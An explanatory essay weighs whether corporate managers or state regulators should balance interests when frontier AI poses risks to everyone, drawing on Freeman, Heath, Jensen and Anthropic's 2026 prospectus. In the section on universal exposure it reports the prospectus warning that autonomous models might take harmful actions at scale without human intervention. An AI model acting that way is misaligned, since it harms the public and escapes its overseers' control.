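# Managers or Public Regulators: Who Should Weigh Interests When AI Risk Falls on Everyone

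## Companies, stakeholders and risks that reach everyone

Stakeholder theory is a family of views in business ethics on which a company's managers have duties to everyone with a stake in the company, such as employees, customers and neighbors, as well as to shareholders. R. Edward Freeman, a management scholar, gave the theory its standard form in the 1980s. Critics have long objected that when a company's conduct affects the whole public, the state rather than its managers should decide how much each person's interests count. The philosopher Joseph Heath has developed this objection most fully, and the economist Michael Jensen supplied a supporting argument about managers who have to pursue several goals at once. The objection has recently been applied to artificial intelligence, because some developers of the most capable systems say the technology could harm everyone alive.

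### Who runs a company, and for whom

In a large publicly traded company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and can fire the senior managers who run the business day to day. Most other people who deal with the company have a fixed claim on it, such as a worker's wage, a lender's interest or a supplier's invoice. Shareholders get whatever remains after the company pays those claims, which may be a great deal or nothing.

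Managers therefore handle other people's money, and those people cannot see most of what managers do with it. Economists call this an agency problem, meaning that it is hard to get someone who acts for others to serve them when they cannot fully observe what that person does. Part of the legal remedy is fiduciary duty, a duty to act loyally for a particular party who depends on one's judgment. A trustee owes this duty to the beneficiary of a trust, and on the traditional view managers owe much the same duty to shareholders.

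Shareholder primacy is the view that managers should run the company in the shareholders' best interests, which usually means making them as much money as possible. Its defenders give two main reasons. The first is ownership. In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) treated executives as employees of the company's owners who must therefore carry out the owners' wishes. Critics answer that shareholders own shares, not the firm itself, and that managers never promised to run it for them alone. The second reason is efficiency. In *The Corporation's Place in Society*, a review of Heath's 2014 book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, the legal scholar Gabriel Rauterberg points out that few economists or corporate lawyers see intrinsic value in shareholders' interests. They favor the pursuit of profit because competition between profit-seeking firms tends to benefit society.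 This defense therefore depends on the pursuit of profit benefiting society, which it can fail to do.

The law leaves managers room to pursue goals other than maximizing profit. Rauterberg cites the legal scholar Einer Elhauge's finding that no US state has a statute imposing a duty to maximize profit, and courts give managers wide discretion over business decisions. Shareholders constrain managers more tightly than the law does, because they can elect a board that will replace a manager whose priorities they dislike.

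Stakeholder theorists and shareholder theorists disagree about what a company should do with the money left after it has paid everyone it has contracted to pay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* entry, shareholder theorists want managers to use it to enrich shareholders, while stakeholder theorists want it to benefit all stakeholders. Under early versions of stakeholder theory, managers were to "balance" stakeholders' interests. Freeman (2013), in *Stakeholder Management and Reputation*, later explained that the word originally suggested harmony more than trade-offs between groups. This clarification is fair, but it helps only where a harmonious solution exists. Where interests conflict, somebody has to decide how much each affected party's interests count, and "stakeholder balancing" refers to that decision in the dispute with Heath. The most demanding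 version of the theory, the multi-fiduciary view, holds that managers owe every stakeholder group the kind of loyalty traditionally reserved for shareholders.

*Stockholders and Stakeholders* (Freeman and Reed, 1983) defines "stakeholder" in two ways. In the narrow sense, a stakeholder is any identifiable group or individual "on which the organization is dependent for its continued survival", such as employees, certain suppliers and key government agencies. In the wide sense, a stakeholder is any identifiable group or individual who can affect the organization's pursuit of its objectives or is affected by that pursuit.

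Freeman and Reed preferred the wide sense of "stakeholder" mainly for strategic reasons. A competitor or a protest group can wreck a company's plan as thoroughly as a supplier can, so planners need to account for it. It does not follow that the company owes its competitors anything. Much of the later dispute comes from using a definition written for planners to decide what companies owe to others.

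### Costs that fall on outsiders

A factory saves $100,000 a year by venting its smoke instead of filtering it. The smoke costs the surrounding households $300,000 a year in illness and ruined washing. Economists call this loss a negative externality because it falls on people who take no part in the factory's sales and the price of its goods does not include it.

The arrangement is also wasteful, because a change could make some people better off without making anyone else worse off. An outcome is called Pareto efficient when no such change is possible. If the households together paid the factory $200,000 a year to run the filter, the factory would come out $100,000 ahead, and so would the households as a group. The deal does not happen because thousands of households cannot easily organize to make it and because, as Rauterberg notes, a right to clean air over one's house is very hard to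 enforce. This is a market failure, meaning that competition does not produce an efficient outcome.

Governments seldom fix the problem by arranging a deal that everybody likes. A legislature that orders the factory to install the filter makes the households $300,000 better off and the owners $100,000 worse off. The households could compensate the owners and still come out ahead, but winners usually don't compensate losers. The legislature has therefore put the households' health ahead of the owners' dividends. That decision is easy when the gains are three times the losses. It gets harder when requiring the filter would close the factory and put half the town out of work, and harder still when nobody knows how harmful the smoke is.

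### Frontier AI and universal exposure

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI develop these models and sell access to them. The models write software, do research, and increasingly act for users with little human supervision.

The worst harm from such a model could reach much further than factory smoke. In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, in which a company must tell investors what could go wrong. Most companies write about competition, regulation and the economy. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic added that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People might misuse the models, for instance to attack infrastructure or, with still worse results, in biology. As the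 systems grow more autonomous, they might also "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Ortutay (2026) noted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic also admitted the models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

Harm on that scale would reach people whether or not they had ever used the product, worked for the company or lived in a country where it does business. They couldn't move away from it, as a household can try to move upwind of a factory. "Universal exposure" means that a risk falls on everyone alive, and possibly on future people as well, since extinction would prevent them from ever existing. Climate change is an earlier example. Rauterberg quotes Nicholas Stern's review for the British government, in which Stern called it "the greatest and widest-ranging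 market failure ever seen". But climate change results from decisions by millions of emitters, whereas a catastrophe of the kind Anthropic described could start with one developer's model.

A prospectus is poor evidence of how likely any of this is, because lawyers have good reason to list a risk and little reason to leave one out, and the listed risks come without probabilities. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher quit in September with a warning that the leading labs are "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of extinction above 10%. These estimates are personal judgments about an event with no precedent, and nobody has a track record to check them against.

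The objection to stakeholder balancing depends on who bears the risk, not on the figure. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic incident. If insurers could not pay, victims would bear much of the cost. That cost would be an externality in the textbook sense, though much larger than usual, because the price of an AI subscription would never have included it.

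### The public-regulation argument

The public-regulation argument starts from universal exposure and concludes that stakeholder balancing is a task for states. Its steps are as follows.

1. Everyone whom a company's conduct affects is a stakeholder in that company. If the conduct puts everyone at risk, everyone is a stakeholder.
2. A duty to everyone is not a special duty of managers.
3. Nobody can hold managers to account for how well they balance many conflicting interests.
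4. States have the authority and the means to weigh everyone's interests.
5. Therefore the weighing belongs to states and not to managers.

The opening premise comes from stakeholder theory, in the wide sense of "stakeholder". A stakeholder theorist could avoid the argument by using the narrow sense instead, but then most of the people a developer's models might kill would have no standing as stakeholders, because the developer does not depend on them for its survival.

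The premise about special duties relies on the difference between special and general duties. A parent has duties to a particular child that strangers do not have, while parents and strangers alike have a duty not to injure people. Heath objects that once the wide definition of a stakeholder includes everybody, the manager's supposed special duty becomes a general duty of social justice. This is the only step in the argument where it matters that the risk reaches *everyone* rather than just many people.

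On the separate question of accountability, Jensen argues that a manager told to maximize several things, with no stated trade-off between them, has no objective, so no one can say whether the manager has failed. This objection would apply equally to a supermarket chain with four stakeholder groups and an AI developer with eight billion people to consider. The question arises for at least one developer, Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), this legal form requires it to balance shareholders' interests with the development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

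The claim about states covers both authority, meaning the right to decide, and means, meaning the knowledge, staff and power to enforce. On authority, Friedman argued that an executive who spends shareholders' money on a social goal is in effect levying a tax and choosing how to spend it, which are functions of government that nobody elected the executive to perform. A government could have the right to regulate AI and still lack the means, for example because it has too few people who understand the technology.

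Even if all four premises are true, they do not establish the conclusion on their own. Showing that managers would weigh interests badly does not show that states would do better, so the argument has to compare the two. It also assumes that states will do the weighing. If they do not, the company will still release its model or withhold it, and either choice favors some people's interests over others', even if no one has compared them.

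### Two conclusions that often run together

The argument supports the conclusion that states should decide how much each party's interests count. People who find it persuasive also tend to conclude that managers owe nothing beyond obedience to the law, but the argument does not support that.

Suppose a legislature has sole authority to decide how much factory smoke a town must tolerate, and has set a limit. A factory then switches to a new solvent that no rule covers, and its manager learns that the fumes are poisonous. The legislature's authority does not permit the manager to vent the fumes just because no rule forbids it yet. Managers, like everyone else, have a duty not to poison people, and they can meet it without deciding whether customers or neighbors matter more.

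Shareholder primacy does not release managers from such duties either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats both shareholder primacy and stakeholder theory as accounts of what managers should aim at within the limits of morality. Even Friedman, the writer most closely associated with the idea that business should stick to profit, asked executives to respect society's basic rules, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". But he also thought that executives overstep their role when they spend more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's own interest requires. So on externalities, the kind of harm that matters most for AI, Friedman comes close to saying that the law is the limit.

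Heath accepts that states should decide how to weigh competing interests, but he rejects the claim that managers have no further duties. On his market failures approach, companies may seek profit but must not profit from market failures, even when doing so is legal. Rauterberg doubts that managers who followed this rule would last long against less scrupulous competitors, but he agrees with the principle. He calls it an illusion that managers have no obligation to do the right thing when a government fails to act, because laws cannot catch every wrong and even responsive democracies struggle to pass desirable laws.

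Heath's position is less simple than this suggests. In Rauterberg's summary, managers should not pollute "beyond what is socially desirable", but someone has to weigh the town's health against its jobs to determine how much pollution that allows. The poisonous solvent is an easy case, but a new AI model that might speed up medical research and might also help somebody build a weapon is a hard one. A manager who wants only to avoid profiting from a market failure may have to weigh interests to find out whether there is one.

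## Whether managers can owe a stakeholder duty to everybody

Heath developed his objection with ordinary companies in mind. On the multi-fiduciary view, a manager faces a moral problem when stakeholder groups want different things. In *Business Ethics without Stakeholders* (2006), Heath argued that this is a poor account of what managers owe people, starting with the question of who counts as a stakeholder.

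### How the duty collapses

Heath objects that on the wide definition, "everyone is a stakeholder in everything". He gives the example of a company that raises its prices, which adds a little to inflation and so affects everyone who uses the currency. A bakery chain that charges more for bread would therefore have the whole country as stakeholders, including people who never eat bread. Samuel Gregg raised a similar worry about multinationals in the Centre for Independent Studies' *Business should go back to moral basics*. Some writers have applied the term to more than people. Heath cites a business ethics textbook that calls the environment "the silent stakeholder".

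A fiduciary duty demands loyalty, and Heath adds that loyalty means partiality. A loyal lawyer favors her client over other people. No manager can favor everyone over everyone else, so a fiduciary duty to everyone is a contradiction. If a stakeholder theorist gives up the partiality, the remaining duty is to treat everyone's interests fairly, which comes from general ethics rather than from the manager's job.

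Only one of the two arguments against such a duty depends on the stakeholders being everybody. The other is that nobody can put each stakeholder's interests ahead of those of all the others, a contradiction that *Can Management Have Multi-Fiduciary Stakeholder Obligations?*, a chapter defending such obligations, raises and then answers. The contradiction already arises with two people. If Ann and Ben want different things, their fiduciary cannot rank Ann above Ben and Ben above Ann. Trust law routinely deals with this problem. A trustee who looks after a fund for two siblings is loyal to both by being evenhanded between them and by putting both ahead of herself and of outsiders.

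Once the group includes all of humanity, there are no outsiders left. The trustee's loyalty would then mean not favoring herself or her employer, which is roughly what citizens expect of a public official. So "contradiction" is too strong a word for a duty to everyone, and Heath can make his point without it. A manager with such a duty would hold something like a public office, and her appointment by a shareholder-elected board does not explain how she came to hold it.

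A duty that collapses into general ethics still exists. Everybody has a duty not to poison the neighbors, but it requires a great deal of someone who runs a chemical plant and almost nothing of a schoolteacher. A general duty can fall mostly on a few people because few are in a position to breach it. Heath's argument shows that being a manager does not in itself create a duty to everyone. It does not settle how much general ethics demands of a person who controls something dangerous.

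### The plant that moves from Detroit to Mexico

A stakeholder theorist can avoid all this by returning to the narrow definition, which counts only groups the company depends on. Heath thinks this is arbitrary. He imagines a company that moves a plant from Detroit to Mexico. The Detroit workers are stakeholders, so the manager must consider their loss. The Mexicans who would get the new jobs are not yet employees, so the company does not depend on them and their gain does not count. Yet they may well be poorer than the Detroit workers and have more at stake. If stakeholders matter because the company's choices affect them, it is hard to see why the manager should consider one group and ignore the other.

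The narrow definition also favors organized groups. A company depends on the goodwill of a union, which can stop production, but not on that of unemployed people scattered across a foreign country. Heath finds the same bias in a well-known scheme by Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood that ranks stakeholders by their salience to managers. A group can move into the top category through skill at politics or at building coalitions. Heath accepts that the scheme is useful for strategy, but he says it "tends to favor the squeaky wheel" when used as a foundation for ethics.

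Freeman's 1984 book advises managers who are putting the stakeholder concept into practice to leave out groups with hardly any influence on the company at the time, in a passage the philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster quotes in *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis* (1991). This is sensible advice for a manager who has limited time and needs to avert a strike. But as a moral rule, it would let an AI developer ignore most of the people its models might kill.

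The charge of arbitrariness is weaker than the charge of bias, though. The Detroit workers may have spent twenty years learning the company's machines and bought houses near the plant because the company was there. These are reasons to think the company owes them something it does not owe to strangers, however needy the strangers are. A theorist who argues this has to explain what creates the special obligation, and some theorists have tried to do so.

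### Loyal to one party, bound by duties to others

Heath explains his alternative to balancing by comparing the manager to a defense attorney. A criminal trial matters to the victim, the witnesses, and a public that wants dangerous people off the streets, but nobody expects the attorney to weigh their interests against her client's or to argue less hard when the client seems guilty. She owes her loyalty only to the client. She still may not bribe a witness or invent evidence, but she can respect those limits without being the victim's fiduciary.

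On this view, managers work for shareholders in the same one-sided way and under the same sort of limits. The comparison answers a common worry about shareholder primacy, that loyalty to one party must mean indifference to everyone else. It also explains why a wrong done to an outsider need not be a breach of loyalty. If a factory poisons a town, its managers have injured the townspeople without betraying their trust, because the townspeople never relied on the managers' judgment.

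But the attorney's one-sidedness is acceptable because a prosecutor argues the opposite case and a judge enforces the rules. Without them, an advocate who pressed every advantage for a guilty client would be much harder to defend. A manager whose product creates a danger that no regulator yet supervises is in a position similar to that advocate's. Even in a working legal system, the American Bar Association's model rules limit the attorney's loyalty by permitting a lawyer to reveal a client's secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury.

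### What the replies can and cannot rescue

Goodpaster anticipated part of Heath's position. His 1991 article distinguishes stakeholder *analysis*, finding out whom a decision affects and how, from stakeholder *synthesis*, acting on that information. In a strategic synthesis, managers attend to other groups only because those groups can help or hurt the shareholders. In a multi-fiduciary synthesis, managers serve all the groups as they would serve shareholders. Goodpaster thought the strategic version gives "business without ethics" and the multi-fiduciary version "ethics without business".

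He answers that duties to people other than shareholders can be real without being fiduciary. Shareholders hire managers to act for them, but they cannot permit managers to do what they may not do themselves. If it would be wrong for a shareholder to poison a river, it is wrong for the manager to do it on the shareholder's behalf. This reply still works when the affected group is all of humanity, because it requires managers to be loyal only to shareholders. But that also means it is no longer a theory of stakeholder balancing, and Heath could accept nearly all of it.

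Goodpaster (2022) later raised another problem with stakeholder thinking in *Times of Insight*, arguing that talk of stakeholders' "interests" has no content until somebody says what is good for people. One of his examples is a maker of extremely violent video games that treats its young customers' wants as decisive and gives little weight to what the games may do to them. He favors the Catholic idea of a common good that includes every person fully, with no trade-offs between them. He cites in support the philosopher Kevin Kinghorn, who says that this idea requires a world where everyone's ultimate welfare coincides, and who credits God with arranging it that way. Goodpaster's account gives a manager without that faith no method for deciding whose interests give way. His complaint about "interests" is still useful, because we can recognize some harms without settling what a good life is.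 Death is one, since almost any account of human flourishing requires being alive.

The management scholar Robert Phillips gives the fullest account of what creates a special obligation to stakeholders. In *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics*, he grounds it in fairness. When people cooperate in a joint effort, a group that accepts the benefits takes on obligations to those who contributed. This explains why the workers in Detroit have a claim that the Mexican applicants lack. It also allows Phillips to count some people as non-stakeholders, which the wide definition does not. He agrees with Heath that if everyone is a stakeholder, "the term is empty and adds no value". On his account, managers should consider groups that have contributed nothing but can help or damage the company, such as activists, only for the sake of those who have contributed.

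The fairness account excludes most of the people whom a danger to humanity would harm. A farmer in Malawi who has never used an AI model has not joined in any effort with its developer. Developers have arguably accepted a benefit from the millions of people whose writing they used to train their models, which could make many more people stakeholders. But many of those writers never agreed to contribute, and people who have published nothing would still be excluded. Phillips also leaves the content of the obligations to discussion among the parties, which is workable for a company and its suppliers but not for all of humanity. These limits are consistent with his theory, because he says that many moral duties exist apart from stakeholder status. A company may have a duty not to harm the environment unnecessarily, for instance, even though the environment is not a stakeholder. The duty not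 to endanger humanity would be another of these, so his theory allows for it but does not provide a basis for it.

Freeman's own defenses of stakeholder theory support both a broad and a narrow reading of "stakeholder." Phillips, Freeman and Wicks (2003), in *What Stakeholder Theory is Not*, try to correct misreadings of the theory and admit that the breadth of the term is both one of the theory's great strengths and one of its main liabilities. Freeman, Wicks and Parmar (2004), in *Stakeholder Theory and "The Corporate Objective Revisited"*, ask managers to say what value they create and what brings their "core stakeholders" together. A company can reasonably put that question to its staff and customers, but humanity as a whole is no company's core stakeholder. Phillips, Barney and colleagues, in *Stakeholder Theory*, a later chapter that Freeman co-wrote, concede that no attempt to set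 the boundary of the term has won universal acceptance.

Another approach is to ask less of managers. The philosopher Jason Brennan reports in a review of Heath's 2014 book, *Joseph Heath, Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, that Freeman and his co-authors now say only that managers should "pay attention" to the interests they affect, and that even shareholder theory counts as a version of stakeholder theory. Brennan calls the result vacuous, which is a little too harsh, since a developer that never asked whom its model might kill would be failing at something important. But paying attention is only Goodpaster's analysis step. A manager learns from it whom a decision affects, but not what to do when those people want different things.

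In *The Ethical and Environmental Limits of Stakeholder Theory*, the legal scholars Eric Orts and Alan Strudler (2002) approach the theory from the opposite side to Heath but reach a similar conclusion. They like it as a rule of thumb for remembering that people besides shareholders have an economic interest in a firm, but they object that it covers too little. Because it concerns human participants in a business, it offers no credible principles about the natural environment. They still want companies to respect environmental values, but on other grounds. Their critique applies easily to AI, because most of the people at risk are not participants in the business.

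*Can Management Have Multi-Fiduciary Stakeholder Obligations?* tries to rescue fiduciary duty by arguing that its point is to stop people from exploiting those who are especially vulnerable and dependent. Everyone alive may be vulnerable to a developer whose model could cause a catastrophe, far more than to a bakery chain. The rationale therefore extends to humanity, at least in part, but at that scale it justifies a ban on exploiting people's helplessness. It gives no reason to think that the developer must also promote the interests of everyone it could hurt.

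### Three ways to affect everyone

Heath's inflation example is less like the case of a lethal AI system than it looks. The argument for public regulation relies on the fact that both affect everyone.

Inflation affects people slightly and in opposite directions. A family with a fixed-rate mortgage gains because the debt shrinks in real terms, while a retiree on a fixed pension loses. A manager who set prices out of concern for the public would have to choose between them, and would barely change the outcome either way. Heath is right that it makes far more sense to give the problem to a central bank and let firms charge what they like.

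Now suppose that releasing a model exposes everyone to the same small added chance of death and benefits nobody. Managers then have no interests to weigh against each other, because everyone has the same complaint and withholding the model would satisfy them all. Endangering more people would only add more people with that complaint. So a risk that reaches everyone does not by itself create a conflict for the state to resolve.

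Real models benefit some people more than others. Let *p* be the chance of death that the release adds, *L* what a given person would lose by dying, and *b* the benefit that person can expect from the release. The release improves the person's prospects if *b* is greater than *p* × *L*. People's interests in the release conflict if this is true of some of them and false of others, but not if it is true of everyone alive or of no one.

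Suppose that *p* is 1 in 10,000 and that the model would speed up cancer research. That research might lower a patient's chance of dying this year from 50% to 40%, a benefit of about ten percentage points against an added risk of 0.01. A healthy thirty-year-old might gain only 1 chance in 100,000 of surviving, so for him the added risk is ten times the benefit. She would favor the model and he would oppose it, and both would be reasoning correctly. The developer's shareholders, who stand to become rich, have a further reason to side with the patient.

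People would disagree even if the benefits were equal. Some would take a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for a large rise in income and others would refuse, just as people already differ over whether to work on an oil rig. They would also disagree about *p*, which nobody knows how to measure for AI. The danger may also be unequal, since an engineered disease would probably kill more people where hospitals are scarce.

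Shared danger therefore requires weighing interests only at some levels of risk. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000, the expected toll among eight billion people is 800,000 deaths, although either nobody would die or everybody would. Reasonable people could differ over whether a leap in medicine is worth that risk. At 1 in 10, the odds of extinction that some people inside AI companies have given, the cancer patient might still say yes, but she would be accepting the risk for her neighbors as well as for herself. A patient may consent to an operation that has a 10% chance of killing her, but neither she nor her surgeon may consent to one that has a 10% chance of killing the rest of the ward. A manager can reject a 1 in 10 risk of extinction for the same reason, without a theory of how to weigh interests.

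Some people not yet born will exist whatever happens, and a disaster that humanity survives could leave them a ruined world. They have a claim against whoever ruins it, much like the claim of people alive today. Extinction is different because it would mean that later generations never exist, and it is unclear whether anyone can wrong a person who never comes into being. The loss of the future may be terrible without wronging anybody, in which case it could not breach a duty to stakeholders, however broadly "stakeholder" is defined.

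Future generations also complicate cases in which everyone alive agrees. Suppose everyone now alive would accept a small risk of extinction to get better medicine sooner. Later generations would share the risk but gain little from the hurry, because the medicine would have arrived a few decades later anyway. Someone has to decide how much their interests count, since a company can't consult them and no stakeholder can bargain for them.

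### Not endangering people and advancing their interests

Both sides of the dispute tend to blur two duties that a manager might owe to everyone. One is to advance everyone's interests. Nobody can fully meet that duty, because money and computing power used for one group's needs cannot go to another's, so the manager has to rank them. The other is not to endanger people. A developer can meet that duty toward eight billion people at once, usually by holding something back. A larger population does not make it harder to meet in the way that a larger family makes it harder to pay for everyone's education.

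Philosophers call a limit of this kind a side constraint, a term that Heath traces to Robert Nozick. It restricts what a person may do while pursuing a goal, rather than being another goal to weigh against the first. Goodpaster suggested something similar for managers in 1991. Under such a constraint, a developer may seek profit, or cures for disease, but may not do so by putting everyone in serious danger. This largely avoids the objection that a manager with many objectives has none, because the constraint does not add an objective.

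The constraint cannot forbid every risk. A rule against all danger would prohibit driving as well as AI, since every driver endangers pedestrians a little. Somebody has to decide how much risk is too much, and for intermediate risks that decision favors either the patient or the healthy thirty-year-old over the other. That decision does seem to belong to the state. But even without a precise limit, a manager can know that some gambles exceed any limit a legislature could reasonably set.

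Some developers would object that holding back does not remove the danger. If a less careful rival will build the same model next year, building it first with better safeguards might leave everyone safer. The duty not to endanger people is then harder to apply, since they face a risk whichever way the manager decides. Even so, she would be comparing two dangers to the same people, which is a smaller task than deciding whose interests matter more. But the comparison depends on what she predicts the rival will do, and her company stands to make a great deal of money if she concludes that the rival will build the model.

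## Whether managers with several objectives can be held to account

A manager can defend releasing a risky model by pointing to the patients it may help, or defend holding it back by pointing to the people it might have hurt. If she may appeal to whichever group suits her, it is hard to see what would count as doing the job badly. The best-known statement of this worry is Michael Jensen's *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), which is the main support for the claim that nobody can hold managers to account for how they balance stakeholders' interests.

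### From many goals to one measure

Jensen's example is a company that wants to maximize both its current-year profit and its market share. Up to a point the two rise together, because more customers bring in more money. Past that point the company can win more customers only by cutting prices or by spending more on advertising and research, and profit falls. Managers could stop where profit peaks, continue until market share peaks, or stop anywhere in between. An instruction to maximize both gives them no reason to prefer any of these choices, so Jensen concludes that a manager with several objectives has no objective.

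His remedy is to state how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. He writes this as a function, *V = f(x, y, ...)*, where *x* and *y* are the things that matter to the company and *f* combines them into a single score, *V*. Both original goals can go into the function as long as *f* fixes a rate of exchange between them. If a point of market share is worth $50 million of profit, managers should keep cutting prices until the next point would cost more than $50 million in profit.

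This reasoning gives no particular grounds for favoring shareholders, because a rule that counted only workers' wages, or only the number of lives saved, would also give managers a definite objective. Jensen needs a further argument to choose among such rules, and he takes it from economics.

Jensen picks the total market value of the firm as the measure, which includes its shares, its debt, and any other financial claims on it. If only the shares counted, the managers of an indebted company could enrich shareholders by gambling with the lenders' money. A company creates value when customers will pay more for what it makes than the labor and materials cost. Jensen argues that society gets the most from its resources if every company maximizes its value, and he cites two centuries of economic research in support.

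Jensen's line about multiple objectives proves only that somebody has to specify the trade-offs, though people often quote it as proof that managers should serve shareholders. The case for maximizing profit or firm value depends on the economics, and Jensen acknowledges that maximizing firm value does not maximize social welfare when there are externalities or monopolies. For example, a factory becomes more valuable by skipping its smoke filter. Jensen assigns such problems to government, which sets the rules under which companies compete. He warns against expecting companies to solve them voluntarily, because a company that takes on costs its competitors avoid is likely to lose to them.

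This concession applies to most of the important risks from frontier AI. Investors can lose no more than they put in. If a company worth $500 billion causes an accident that does $50 trillion of damage, its investors bear at most 1% of the harm. A manager who maximizes the value of the firm will therefore give the accident about a hundredth of the weight it deserves. The risk of extinction is even harder for markets to price, because nobody who bet on it correctly would be alive to collect.

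Jensen gives a good reason to want a clear measure, but his own account also gives a reason to distrust firm value as the measure in this case. He could reply that a government should correct the error by taxing or forbidding the risk, after which managers can go back to maximizing value. But until the government acts, a manager who follows Jensen's rule will still make the error.

### Three release plans

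Suppose a developer has finished a new model and can sell it to everyone at once (Plan A), delay the sale for more testing (Plan B), or sell it only to customers it has vetted (Plan C). The table gives invented figures for each plan's earnings and its safety score out of 100. The last three columns add the two together in billions of dollars, each using a different dollar value for a point of safety.

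| Plan | Earnings | Safety score | Total at $0.1bn a point | Total at $0.2bn a point | Total at $0.4bn a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10bn | 60 | **16** | 22 | 34 |
| B | $7bn | 80 | 15 | **23** | 39 |
| C | $4bn | 90 | 13 | 22 | **40** |

Moving from plan A to plan B gives up $3 billion for 20 points of safety, or $0.15 billion a point. Moving from B to C gives up another $3 billion for only 10 points, or $0.3 billion a point. Plan A is therefore best if a point of safety is worth less than $0.15 billion, C is best if it is worth more than $0.3 billion, and B is best in between.

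If the board sets the value at $0.2 billion before the manager chooses, and she picks A, the board can tell her that she was wrong and by how much. If she may instead announce the value after choosing, she can defend any of the three plans without lying, since reasonable people could hold any of these values. But if her bonus depends on revenue, she will probably find the case for $0.1 billion persuasive.

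"No objective" is still an exaggeration. A plan D that earned $8 billion and scored 50 on safety would do worse than A on both counts, so it would not be the best choice whatever value was placed on safety. A manager who picked D would have failed even if nobody had told her how to trade safety against money.

The board can also check whether her decisions are consistent. By choosing B, she implies that a point of safety is worth between $0.15 billion and $0.3 billion. If a month later she turns down a fix that would add five points for $0.25 billion, she is refusing to pay $0.05 billion a point, and the board can ask what has changed. This check doesn't require a formula, but the board has to know which options she had and how each scored. Usually the manager knows this and the people checking on her do not.

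Auditors can verify earnings, at least after the fact, but a safety score depends on the judgment of whoever runs the tests. If the manager's own staff raise plan A's score from 60 to 75, A comes out ahead at any value below $0.4 billion a point. Fixing the trade-off in advance therefore does little to hold managers to account when they also supply the measurements.

### Several tasks and several bosses

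Jensen had asked whether a manager with several goals can make a reasoned choice. In *Stakeholder Theory, Corporate Governance and Public Management*, Joseph Heath and the philosopher Wayne Norman (2004) extended the argument by using two problems from the economics of agency to ask whether anyone could control such a manager.

The multitask problem arises when one person has several tasks and some are harder to measure than others. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the theory in the early 1990s. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, teachers will drill for the test and spend less time on curiosity or good manners, which the test doesn't measure. The school can accept this, or it can weaken the reward for test scores, which gives teachers less reason to work hard at anything. A company that wants both profit and safety faces the same choice,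 because profit is easier to measure. A manager can also blame poor earnings on her care for safety, and the board can't easily tell whether the cause was care or incompetence.

The multiprincipal problem arises when one person answers to several bosses who want different things. A manager who picks plan A can tell her safety staff that the investors insisted on it. If she picks plan C, she can tell the investors that the safety staff would have resigned over anything else. Each group sees only part of what she does, and each may rely on the others to monitor her. If she answered to all eight billion people, almost none of whom know who she is, they would monitor her very little.

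Heath and Norman were writing soon after the collapse of Enron, an American energy company whose executives had hidden its debts. They pointed out that Enron's shareholders were among the chief victims, although many people took the scandal as proof that managers had cared too much about shareholders. Enron's managers had failed the one group they were supposed to serve, on the goal that is easiest to measure. If boards cannot keep managers loyal to a single group, managers will hardly be easier to control when they have more groups to serve.

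Freeman and colleagues drew the opposite lesson in the same year. They accepted that shareholder theory condemns what Enron's executives did, but argued that managers who see making money as their only responsibility find it easier to rationalize risky and unethical conduct, and eventually illegal conduct. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Freeman and colleagues were explaining what might tempt a manager to cheat, while Heath and Norman were explaining why nobody would catch her. A company could adopt a broad statement of purpose to reduce the temptation and still need a narrow, checkable standard to catch managers who cheat anyway.

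### The record of state-run companies

Heath and Norman looked for evidence in state-owned companies. For much of the twentieth century, states in Europe and Canada ran railways, airlines and energy companies, and expected them to protect jobs, serve remote regions or hold down prices as well as cover their costs. The managers had broad social duties and no private shareholders pressing them for profit, so stakeholder management had a fair chance to work there.

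In 1967, a French committee under the civil servant Simon Nora reported on the country's public enterprises. It wanted the state to give managers commercial freedom and to pay openly for any public service it asked them to provide. Suppose a ministry wants the railway to keep a rural line that loses 10 million francs a year. Under Nora's approach, the ministry names the line and pays the 10 million, so the managers cannot blame the line if they lose another 50 million elsewhere.

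Canada moved in a similar direction. Its state railway, Canadian National, adopted a more commercial approach in 1974, and the Air Canada Act of 1978 directed the national airline's board to consider sound business principles, including profit. Governments could have required these companies to pursue any mix of social goals, but they chose to demand less.

Other cases concern how state-run companies treated the public. The French state held large stakes in oil companies to pursue a national oil policy, but the companies came to behave much like private ones. Heath and Norman also cite the economist Joseph Stiglitz on pollution controls and nuclear reactors, where public ownership did not improve conduct as its supporters had expected.

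Nuclear reactors are the closest of these cases to AI, because a bad accident would harm people who never bought electricity from the plant. The managers of a state-owned reactor do not get rich by skimping on safety, but they still have budgets and output targets to meet, which give them reasons to cut corners. Regulators may also have less power over them, since a fine on a state-owned plant only moves money from one public account to another.

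This record is suggestive but weak evidence. Heath and Norman selected episodes from a few countries, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, and did not compare state-run companies with a matched group of private ones. State ownership also brings problems unrelated to how many goals managers have. Managers who expect the state to cover their losses have little reason to control costs, a problem the Hungarian economist János Kornai called the soft budget constraint. A railway with a soft budget might waste as much money with one goal as with five. Ministers also interfere, for example by blocking layoffs before an election.

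These causes are hard to separate in the case of Singapore Airlines. The state has controlled it for decades, and it has made a profit in most years, so state ownership alone doesn't have to ruin a company. But the government told the airline early on to run as a business and not to count on subsidies. It had both a clear goal and a hard budget, so its success doesn't show which mattered more.

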